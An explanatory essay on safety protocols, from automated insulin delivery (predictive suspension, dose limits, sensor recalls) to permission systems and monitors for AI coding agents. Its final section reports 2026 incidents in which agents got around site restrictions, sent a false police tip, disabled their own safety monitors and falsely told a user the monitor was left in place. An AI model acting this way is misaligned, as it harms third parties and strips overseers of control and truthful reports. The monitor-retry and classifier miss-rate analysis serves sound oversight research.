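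*Current Diabetes Technology* describes predictive suspension in Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first commercial system to adjust background insulin automatically. The feature stops insulin up to 30 minutes before glucose would reach a preset low, then restarts it once glucose has recovered, to keep glucose from rising too high. The FDA's *Product Classification* treats controllers that only suspend and resume insulin as a separate type of device. In February 2026, the agency cleared Medtronic's predictive suspension software as a separate product (*510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

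Suspension can only withhold insulin, so other limits have to prevent an overdose. One limit accounts for "insulin on board", the insulin from earlier doses that is still working. If one unit lowers a person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the person is at 240 with a target of 120, they need three units. Five minutes later the reading has hardly changed, because the insulin has barely begun to act. A program that didn't count earlier doses would deliver three more units, and if it did this every five minutes, it would have given 21 units after half an hour, enough to lower glucose by 840 mg/dL. Subtracting the insulin on board reduces the second dose to zero.

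A maximum dose limits the effect of an error in the dose calculation. With a maximum of two units, a single wrong dose lowers this person's glucose by at most 80 mg/dL. That could still cause a low if they started at 130 mg/dL. Repeated wrong doses also add up, so the system needs both limits.

If the sensor stops sending readings, the program has nothing to base a forecast on. According to an FDA summary of Insulet's Omnipod 5, reproduced by the device database Innolitics, after 20 minutes without data the system gives no more than the preset basal rate, the steady trickle of insulin that a person needs even without eating. It returns to full automation when a valid reading arrives. The preset rate is the closest thing the system has to a safe state. It prevents ketoacidosis and is unlikely to cause a sudden low, but it can't respond if the user goes for a run or falls ill.

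*A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* applies run-time assurance to insulin dosing. It pairs a program that has learned to choose doses with a separate limiter, and tests the pair on 20 simulated patients. A model of the body is less certain than a model of a train's brakes, because one unit of insulin affects the same person differently depending on the time of day, exercise and illness.

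### Rules and simulated patients

The system that the FDA authorized in December 2019 was Control-IQ, a controller from the pump manufacturer Tandem. The agency also set conditions for later controllers that work with separately cleared sensors and pumps. These conditions, known as special controls, appear in the FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022). Among other things, a manufacturer has to provide:

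- clinical data from people who are representative of the intended users, and a study showing that such people can operate the device safely;
- tests showing that treatment stays safe when the devices lose contact with each other and when they reconnect;
- an analysis that links every hazard to a control and shows that the control works in the final design;
- a log of commands, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections.

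The controller may normally take readings only from sensors that the FDA has cleared for this purpose, and command only pumps that it has cleared. The special controls set no maximum failure rate. Much of the text instead requires evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA". Like the UN rules for driverless vehicles, this leaves the regulator to judge how much evidence is enough, but a new manufacturer, unlike a carmaker, can compare its device with one that the agency has already cleared.

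Before testing a controller on people, developers test it on simulated patients. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator from the universities of Virginia and Padova as a substitute for animal trials. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* describes its 300 virtual patients, split equally among adults, adolescents and children. Equations represent how each patient digests a meal and how insulin and glucose move through the body, and the simulator adds the errors of a real sensor and pump.

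Simulating one day for one patient takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, so one computer could simulate a year for all 300 patients in about two and a half days. The simulations can include situations too dangerous to create in a real trial, such as a large dose with no meal. Good results in the simulator do not guarantee good results in people, according to *Diabetes Technology*. Simulation mainly helps developers rule out bad designs.

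According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, the 2008 and 2013 versions of the simulator left out how a person's response to insulin changes over the day, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast and at dinner. A controller that gave too little insulin every morning could have passed testing in the simulator. The 2017 version added these daily changes.

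### The 2019 trial

The main trial of Control-IQ, published in 2019, randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 or older to either the system or a sensor and pump without automatic adjustment. *New closed-loop insulin systems* gives the six-month results. Time in range (the share of the day that glucose is in the target range) rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, an increase of about two and a half hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the control group.

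UVA Health's *Artificial pancreas system better controls blood glucose levels than current technology* reports that nobody in either group had a severe low, and that one Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis because of a fault in the insulin delivery equipment. The trial covered about 84 person-years, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one severe low per 28 person-years for the two groups together, and a weaker bound for Control-IQ users alone.

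Real rates may not be far below that. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* followed roughly 100 people for a year after they started using Omnipod 5. They had three severe lows, down from eight the year before, and six hospital visits for high glucose or ketoacidosis, down from 15. These decreases are encouraging, but the numbers are small and there was no control group.

Neither study separates the effect of the safety protocol from that of the controller. *Efficacy and safety of automated insulin delivery in children aged 2–6 years* (2026) comes closer. In this Medtronic-funded trial, children used a newer system, the MiniMed 780G, both in full automatic mode and in manual mode with only predictive suspension switched on. Automatic mode gave significantly more time in range, so the controller improved glucose levels more than suspension alone did. There were no severe lows, and one case of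 ketoacidosis occurred in automatic mode, but the investigators judged it unrelated to the device. The trial was too small to show whether the controller made emergencies rarer.

### Handling meals without being told

Most current systems are "hybrid", meaning that they adjust background insulin automatically but the user has to announce each meal, usually by entering the amount of carbohydrate. Without this announcement, the system has to infer the meal from rising glucose. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of programs that try to detect meals without an announcement. The programs typically took 25 to 40 minutes to detect a meal, by which time glucose is already rising and the insulin still needs time to work.

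In the median study, the program detected 88% of meals, and 93% of its detections were correct. For someone who eats three meals a day, it would miss a meal about every three days and detect a nonexistent one about every five days. A false detection is more dangerous than a missed meal if the system responds with a full meal dose. Many of these results come from simulations, though Ibrahim and colleagues found that simulations generally produced more false detections than tests in people.

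Recent trials have nevertheless gone well. In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 73 adults using an open-source system to stop or continue announcing meals for 12 weeks. At the end, time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. According to the conference abstract, *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)*, the researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to seven percentage points. The adjusted loss was 2.2 points, and its 95% interval, from a loss of 6.2 to a gain of 1.7, was within that limit. A loss of 6.2 points would mean about an hour and a half less in range each day.

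The loss was larger in the first human trial of Medtronic's planned successor, MiniMed Vivera. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that 24 adults spent 82.3% of the time in range when they announced every meal, 73.8% (about two hours a day less) when they announced none, and 76.7% when they announced meals as they pleased. Very low readings, below 54 mg/dL, took up no more than 0.3% of the time in any phase. The participants already had well-controlled diabetes, and each phase lasted only three weeks.

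CamAPS Liberty, a mode that users can switch on in an existing app, needs no announcements and received its European CE mark in January 2026 (Close Concerns, *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature*). In a study of 26 adults and 12 adolescents, time in range improved by 13% over eight weeks, according to diabetes-news' *Spannende Kongress-Neuigkeiten zu AID-Systemen* (2026). The mode is not recommended in pregnancy or for children under 13 because nobody has studied it in these groups (Hillis, 2026, *CamAPS Liberty®*). Close Concerns, a diabetes news service, asked what the system falls back on if something fails and whether anything returns the user to manual mode.

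In October 2026, researchers led by Brynn Marks of the charity Breakthrough T1D proposed a common standard for fully automated systems. The lowest class requires glucose to be between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than 50% of the time, roughly equivalent to 70% in the usual range, and below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time (Isaacs, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). By that rough conversion, Vivera without announcements would just reach the lowest class, and the open-source system would just miss it. The proposal also requires evidence that users feel better off, but does not prescribe a technology. Systems based on neural networks are already in phase 3 trials, although it is uncertain how fast they adapt to day-to-day changes in a user's activity.

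### Alarms, exits and people who gave up

Hybrid systems depend on what the user enters. If someone takes six units for a meal and then doesn't eat it, that dose is enough to lower their glucose by 240 mg/dL, using the figures from the earlier example. The system can stop the background insulin but not the action of the meal dose, so its last resort is an alarm that prompts the user to eat sugar.

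People do not always respond to glucose alarms. *Can Glucose Alarm Fatigue Threaten the Absolute Clinical Benefit* cites a survey in which about a quarter of parents and caregivers of children with diabetes admitted not responding when alarms went off repeatedly. In another study, half the people who had stopped using a glucose sensor blamed too many alarms.

Some systems also hand control back to the user. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports that participants in the trial of a later Medtronic system left automatic mode 1.2 times a week on average. Sometimes they switched it off themselves, but often the system had been running on a safe basal rate and timed out because the sensor had expired or needed calibration. About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, roughly one every three weeks per person. A sleeping user then has to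 wake and fix the sensor, or go without automatic adjustment until morning.

The burden was heavier with the 670G. Users had to prick a finger and calibrate the sensor at least every 12 hours, or about 730 times a year, and whenever the pump prompted them. Lal, Basina and colleagues (2019), in *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, followed 84 children and adults who started using the 670G. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that a third of users in a similar study had stopped using the automatic mode within 12 months. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports that nearly one-fifth of first-time users in a separate study gave up, mainly because they struggled with the technical demands. *Closed-loop systems* lists sensor error alerts, calibrations and excess alarms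 among the main reasons for stopping.

A safety protocol cannot protect someone who has switched it off, as the designers of Auto GCAS also recognized. The people who had the most to gain from the 670G's automatic mode may have been the most likely to stop using it. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* cites preliminary studies in which people with higher long-term glucose levels used the mode less, perhaps because keeping it running felt like extra work.

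Newer systems require less from their users. *The changing landscape* reports that typical users of several later systems kept them in automatic mode more than 80% of the time, and in the Omnipod 5 study only nine people stopped within a year. Periods without automation still matter, however. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial of a fully automated system in 26 people on dialysis, in which the only episode of severe low blood sugar during the automated period happened while the program was not running. A safety case that left out such periods would overstate the system's safety for the person wearing it.

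Even with full automation, the user would still have to deal with equipment failure. *Fully closed-loop systems* (Lal, Braune and colleagues, 2026) sets out the stages from manual control to full automation, and the user has this task at every stage.

### When the readings or the records are wrong

A controller normally relies on one glucose sensor, as the 737 MAX's MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor. In November 2025, Abbott told customers to stop using certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because they could read too low. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports 860 serious injuries and seven deaths worldwide by 7 January 2026. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected.

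The FDA attributes the danger to users' own decisions, such as skipping insulin or eating too much because of a false low reading. It does not say how many of those harmed had an automated system. But these sensors can also supply readings to automated systems, and predictive suspension could then withhold insulin because of a false low. If a sensor read 80 mg/dL too low, a controller with a target of 110 mg/dL would hold the user at 190. If the reading stayed at 60 regardless of the user's actual glucose, suspension would never end unless the designers had limited its duration.

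A sensor that reads too high creates the opposite danger, because the controller gives insulin the user does not need. Abbott recalled some Libre 3 sensors for this fault in September 2024, after two reported injuries, according to ACP (2024). The FDA's rule that controllers may use only cleared sensors does not prevent either problem, since the faulty batches belonged to a cleared model. The usual independent check is a finger-prick test, which the FDA recommends when readings don't match symptoms, so it depends on the user noticing the mismatch.

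A controller can also have the right glucose reading but a wrong record of how much insulin the user received. In 2026 Insulet announced that some Omnipod pods might have a small tear in their tubing that let insulin leak out before it reached the body. The announcement covered about 7 million pods, and the company had received 24 reports of serious harm and no reports of deaths. As the sensor showed glucose rising, the controller would try to give more insulin. But it would count the leaked insulin as insulin on board, so the limit meant to prevent an overdose could hold back some of the insulin the user needed.

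In the most recent case, the pump's own safety protocol stopped insulin delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) describes a November recall of certain Tandem Mobi pumps that could detect a blockage in the tubing when there was none. The pump then suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. By 28 October, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths. This latched protocol makes sense for a real blockage, because insulin can build up behind it and arrive all at once when it clears. But a user who sleeps through a false alarm gets no insulin until they wake and restart delivery.

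Making the detector less sensitive would reduce false alarms but miss more real blockages, and pumps already miss many problems with the tubing. *Insulin infusion sets associated with adverse events* describes a survey in which 59 of the 118 people who answered the question said they had received no blockage alarm when they had catheter trouble. A pump could instead try a small dose after a few minutes and resume the basal rate if the insulin flowed normally. This would end many false alarms without waking anyone, but designers would have to show that the retries could not add up to a dangerous dose behind a real blockage.

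## Software agents that need permission to act

A software agent is a program in which a large language model pursues a goal by choosing one action after another, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. The designers of an insulin controller can cap the dose because the controller can only deliver more or less insulin, but an agent can do almost anything that its user's computer allows. Each action starts as a tool call, a written request that ordinary software then carries out. Safety protocols for agents operate after the model makes the request and before the software carries it out.

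### Fixed rules, isolation, checks and approval

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, combines several kinds of protection.

Fixed permission rules settle the routine cases. The agent may read and search files without asking, because this changes nothing. It may also edit files in the project folder, because the user can review and reverse those edits with version control software, which keeps earlier versions. Users can add their own rules, such as one that lets the agent run a program that tidies code.

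A sandbox limits the damage from a mistake by confining the agent to a closed-off part of the computer, usually without network access. Without the network, the agent can't send a password to a stranger, but it also can't download a library. Anthropic considers sandboxes safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

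Other actions go for approval to a person or, in "auto mode", to a classifier, which is a second language model that allows or blocks each action. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations because they could influence the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages because they might contain an attacker's instructions. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user, or ends the program if no user is available.

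### Following one action through a rule

Fixed rules can be more detailed than a list of permitted tools. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which each rule has a trigger, conditions to check and a response to enforce. A rule about deleting files outside the project folder could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_outside_deletion
trigger
    PythonREPL
check
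    is_destructive_cmd
    !is_inside_project
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the moment before the agent runs Python code. The two conditions are short functions that return true or false, and "!" means "not". The function is_destructive_cmd is one of the paper's examples, and is_inside_project is invented.

Suppose a user asks the agent to free some disk space, and the agent proposes code that deletes a folder of old photographs. AgentSpec intercepts the code before it runs. Because the code is destructive and the folder is outside the project, AgentSpec shows the user the proposed action and waits for approval. If the user approves, the code runs; otherwise, the agent's task ends. If the folder had been inside the project, the code would have run without a prompt.

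A rule can also stop the agent at once, run a prepared action, or tell the agent which rule it was about to break and let it plan again. A prepared action might move the photographs to a recycle bin instead of deleting them.

This rule has every part of a safety protocol. In the safe state, the photographs still exist and the agent is waiting. The release condition is the user's consent. The functions are the weak point. If is_destructive_cmd recognizes only commands that delete files, it will miss code that overwrites the photographs with blank images. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule system for agents, cautions that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong or incomplete.

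### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a programming agent with 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two of the 25 categories, the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instruction had asked for. Without those categories, the rules flagged 91% of cases, consistent with the paper's claim of more than 90%. The researchers then acted as the user and let 58 of the 333 flagged programs run because they were harmless. About one in six permission prompts was therefore a nuisance activation, even in a test of risky instructions.

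In tests with a simulated household robot, AgentSpec stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks the robot completed fell from 59% to 54%. The checks took one to three milliseconds. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test, so the results show that the language can express useful rules, but not that the rules will catch a hazard their author did not think of.

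In a further experiment, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules using a tenth of the risky programs as examples, and those rules caught 87% of the rest. Some rules failed because they protected only the files named in the examples. In the robot tests, a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely led to a rule that banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

Research from 2026 suggests that blocking bad actions is easier than getting a task done safely. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) distinguishes "safe success", where the agent reaches the goal within the rules, from "unsafe success", where it breaks them to get there. In customer-service tasks, the checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This summary comes from *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues,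 2026), a review of 38 studies that gives the lowest grade of certainty to seven of the field's nine main claims because each rests on one or two studies.

Other tests found small effects or none. *OSGuard* (2026) gave an agent computer tasks with an added hazard, such as a file it could destroy while pursuing its goal. Adding a guard model left the safe success rate at 62.2% and cut unsafe completions only from 37.8% to 33.3%. The percentages fit a test of 45 tasks in which the guard made one unsafe run safe and halted two others, one unsafe and one that would have succeeded. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its own checks before consequential actions.

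*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed checks raised task success as well as safety. In its tests, a forbidden action could silently corrupt the records and make the task impossible to finish, and blocking the action prevented this. The agent's response to a block seems to matter as much as the block itself. *Soteria* (2026) therefore checks a plan in advance and gives the agent a permitted way to continue when it blocks a call.

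Agents need some help to take consequential actions correctly. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) required an agent to establish the necessary facts before taking such an action, then use the right tool on the right target. The best of ten combinations of model and software met every condition in 67.2% of cases.

### Why an agent is harder to protect than a vehicle

Train protection software has a clear hazard to prevent, because two trains must never occupy the same place. For an agent, the same command can be routine or disastrous. Deleting a folder is harmless if it holds temporary copies but serious if it holds the only copy, and it also matters whether the user wanted it gone. In an example from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program), and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant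 only those on their own machine. Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its classifier had let through and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

Translating a written policy into exact rules doesn't remove this difficulty. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language kept the meaning. A monitor would enforce the incorrect translations as strictly as the correct ones.

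Agents also lack a common physical model. One formula for stopping distance covers every way a train can approach a signal, but no single formula covers deleting a file, paying an invoice and posting a message. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that vehicles and robots with language models keep an explicit model of objects, positions and movements, so that a monitor can check rules against it. An agent's designers would need a separate model of each tool's effects, and those effects can combine. An agent may be allowed to read a customer list and to send emails, but not to email the list to a stranger. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses this with rules that track data from one action to the next, even when several agents handle it. Dantas and colleagues find that the guarantees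 of most existing monitors cover only single steps or short sequences.

Stopping an agent may not make its work safe. If an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database and stops after 600, neither database is complete. A safe state for an agent is one from which someone can restore what was there before. This is why Claude Code can allow edits in a project folder under version control without a permission prompt. Sending an email or completing a payment leaves no such safe state, so the protocol has to act before the agent does either.

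### A monitor whose agent can try again

Letting a blocked agent try another way keeps the task going, but it also gives the monitor more chances to make a mistake. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, examine this problem for any system that proposes actions to a monitor. Suppose the monitor wrongly allows 5% of unsafe actions, and its errors on different actions are independent. If the agent keeps proposing unsafe actions until one passes, the probability that one gets through within k attempts is

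1 − 0.95^k

If a monitor has a 5% chance of missing each action it should block, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one such action gets through is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to defeat the monitor, as long as it keeps trying different actions. If the monitor always missed either all of the attempts or none of them, retrying would make no difference.

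Wan and colleagues prove what a monitor needs if its guarantee is to hold for every possible agent. It must determine a whole set of permitted actions, and the figure to control is the probability that this set contains any unsafe action at all. An agent that picks the worst permitted action every time can then do no worse than that probability, however often it tries. If the probability is at most α₁ at the first step, α₂ at the second and so on, the chance of a safety violation over T steps is at most

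α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

where η is the chance that the designers' own safety argument fails. With 200 steps, a risk of 0.001% at each and η of 0.1%, the bound is 0.3%. Neither the number of attempts nor anything about the agent appears in it.

A fixed rule such as "edits inside the project folder" defines a set of actions, while Claude Code's classifier judges one action at a time. In one of Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions. Claude Code brings in the user after three blocks. If misses were independent, at least one of three dangerous attempts would get through 43% of the time before that limit was reached. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier is likely to judge similar attempts alike and many second attempts are safe. The calculation still shows why the protocol should limit retries.

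A second theorem concerns what the monitor cannot observe. Suppose an action is safe in one situation and unsafe in another. Let α be the chance that the monitor's permitted set contains an unsafe action in the unsafe situation, β the chance that it blocks the action in the safe one, and δ a measure, from 0 to 1, of how well its observations distinguish the two. Then

α + β + δ ≥ 1

If a folder might hold either spare copies or the only copies, and both look the same to the monitor, then δ is 0. To allow at most 1% of deletions that would destroy the only copies, the monitor must also block at least 99% of harmless deletions. A better classifier with the same information cannot avoid this. The monitor needs more information, for instance from the user, or an action that is safe in both cases, such as moving the folder to a backup.

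These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The agent must be able to act only through the monitor, and the designers need a separately certified fallback for when the monitor permits no action. They also need to know which actions are safe in each state, which is the hardest part for software. The proof covers a single monitor on a single channel, but an agent may have a command line, a browser and an email account, each with its own checks.

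### How carefully people review prompts

An agent can ask the user for information it lacks, but users approve nearly everything. Anthropic reported an acceptance rate of 93% in its account of how it built auto mode, and 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates alone don't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do consider the direction of the work, although they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

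According to jc-aiwiki's notes on an earlier Anthropic study, users rely more on full automatic approval as they gain experience, from 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. They also interrupt the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% to about 9%. CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* repeats the company's interpretation that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in when needed. Stepping in works when an agent is slowly going in the wrong direction, but a deletion can finish before anyone reacts.

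To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work with an agent. At one point in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers caught only six commands that auto mode had missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have meant a prompt at every step.

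The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people protecting their own data may do better. Anthropic also has a financial interest in the results because it sells the product. Its data from actual use are consistent with the test results, however. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

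Other tests of the classifier gave quite different error rates:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, after improvements | 7% |

The classifier's fast first stage blocks 8.5% of ordinary actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders those. This removes most of the false blocks. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4%. However, the second stage also raises the share of dangerous actions missed in 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the 17% figure is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%.

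### Asking less often

These figures support sending people fewer, better-chosen prompts. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, manual approval gives the user 10,000 prompts, of which only ten matter. If a classifier with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-block rate referred every block to the user, the user would see about 48 prompts, eight of them for dangerous actions. People are more likely to read a prompt carefully if one in six reveals a real problem than if almost none do. Fewer prompts also avoid the kind of queue that formed when San Francisco's robotaxis all requested help at once.

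The objection is that nobody reviews the other two dangerous actions. A careful person who checked every command might have caught them, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for such a person. It still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems. The classifier's errors may also cluster in the ambiguous cases where human judgement would help most. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test in which an earlier version missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. That rate is weak evidence about everyday work, but it is a reason not to rely on one average.

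Whether to use a classifier or a human reviewer depends on who the reviewer would be and what they would review. The evidence favours the classifier over a developer who approves a hundred routine commands a day. But an irreversible change to a company's main database is worth delaying for review by a person who has time and knows the system. A protocol can use both if it always escalates certain irreversible actions to a person, regardless of the classifier's output, and keeps the list of those actions short.

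### The incidents of 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that during evaluations and internal use, Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, some of which belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the company attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

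Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that Anthropic described these cases as having "minimal real-world impact". In one of them, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The department's system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took more than two months to discover the incident. A protocol that relies on someone correcting mistakes afterwards needs to detect them much sooner.

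Anthropic cut live internet access for its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* also reports that the company is fixing training exercises that rewarded models for getting around restrictions, and that its new detection tools blocked every reported case in tests. As with Cruise's software update, success on known cases is weaker evidence of success on new ones. Cutting internet access does not depend on recognizing new cases, but it also prevents tests of how agents behave on the live internet.

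Anthropic now uses a latched protocol for the most serious triggers, so the agent can no longer try another way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI reported on 20 October that agents in two internal programming jobs that month had weakened the system meant to detect misbehaviour by AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* quotes the company as saying that the agents "interpreted routine coding instructions as permission" to do so. One agent later told its user, falsely, that it had left the monitor in place. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), no automatic system stopped either job.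 CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* mentions several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

These cases violate the assumption that the agent can act only through the monitor. If the agent can change or remove the monitor, Wan and colleagues' bound no longer applies, however accurate the monitor is. A fighter pilot may switch off Auto GCAS because the pilot is responsible for the aircraft and may know that a sensor has failed. An agent has no comparable authority, so it should not have permission to change the settings that control its monitoring.

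OpenAI has told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for how each category of agent-launched work is monitored, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. Shutting down unmonitored work is the more robust measure because it doesn't depend on working out what an agent intended. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (The Pulse of NH, 2026) reports that the agents' behaviour may be an example of what OpenAI calls "benign" over-persistence. The company says it has no satisfying explanation yet and is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring in particular.

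Neither company's account includes the number of tasks its agents carried out over the same period, so a failure rate cannot be calculated from the incidents. The companies also found these cases by searching their own records, which may contain less evidence when an agent has switched off its monitor.
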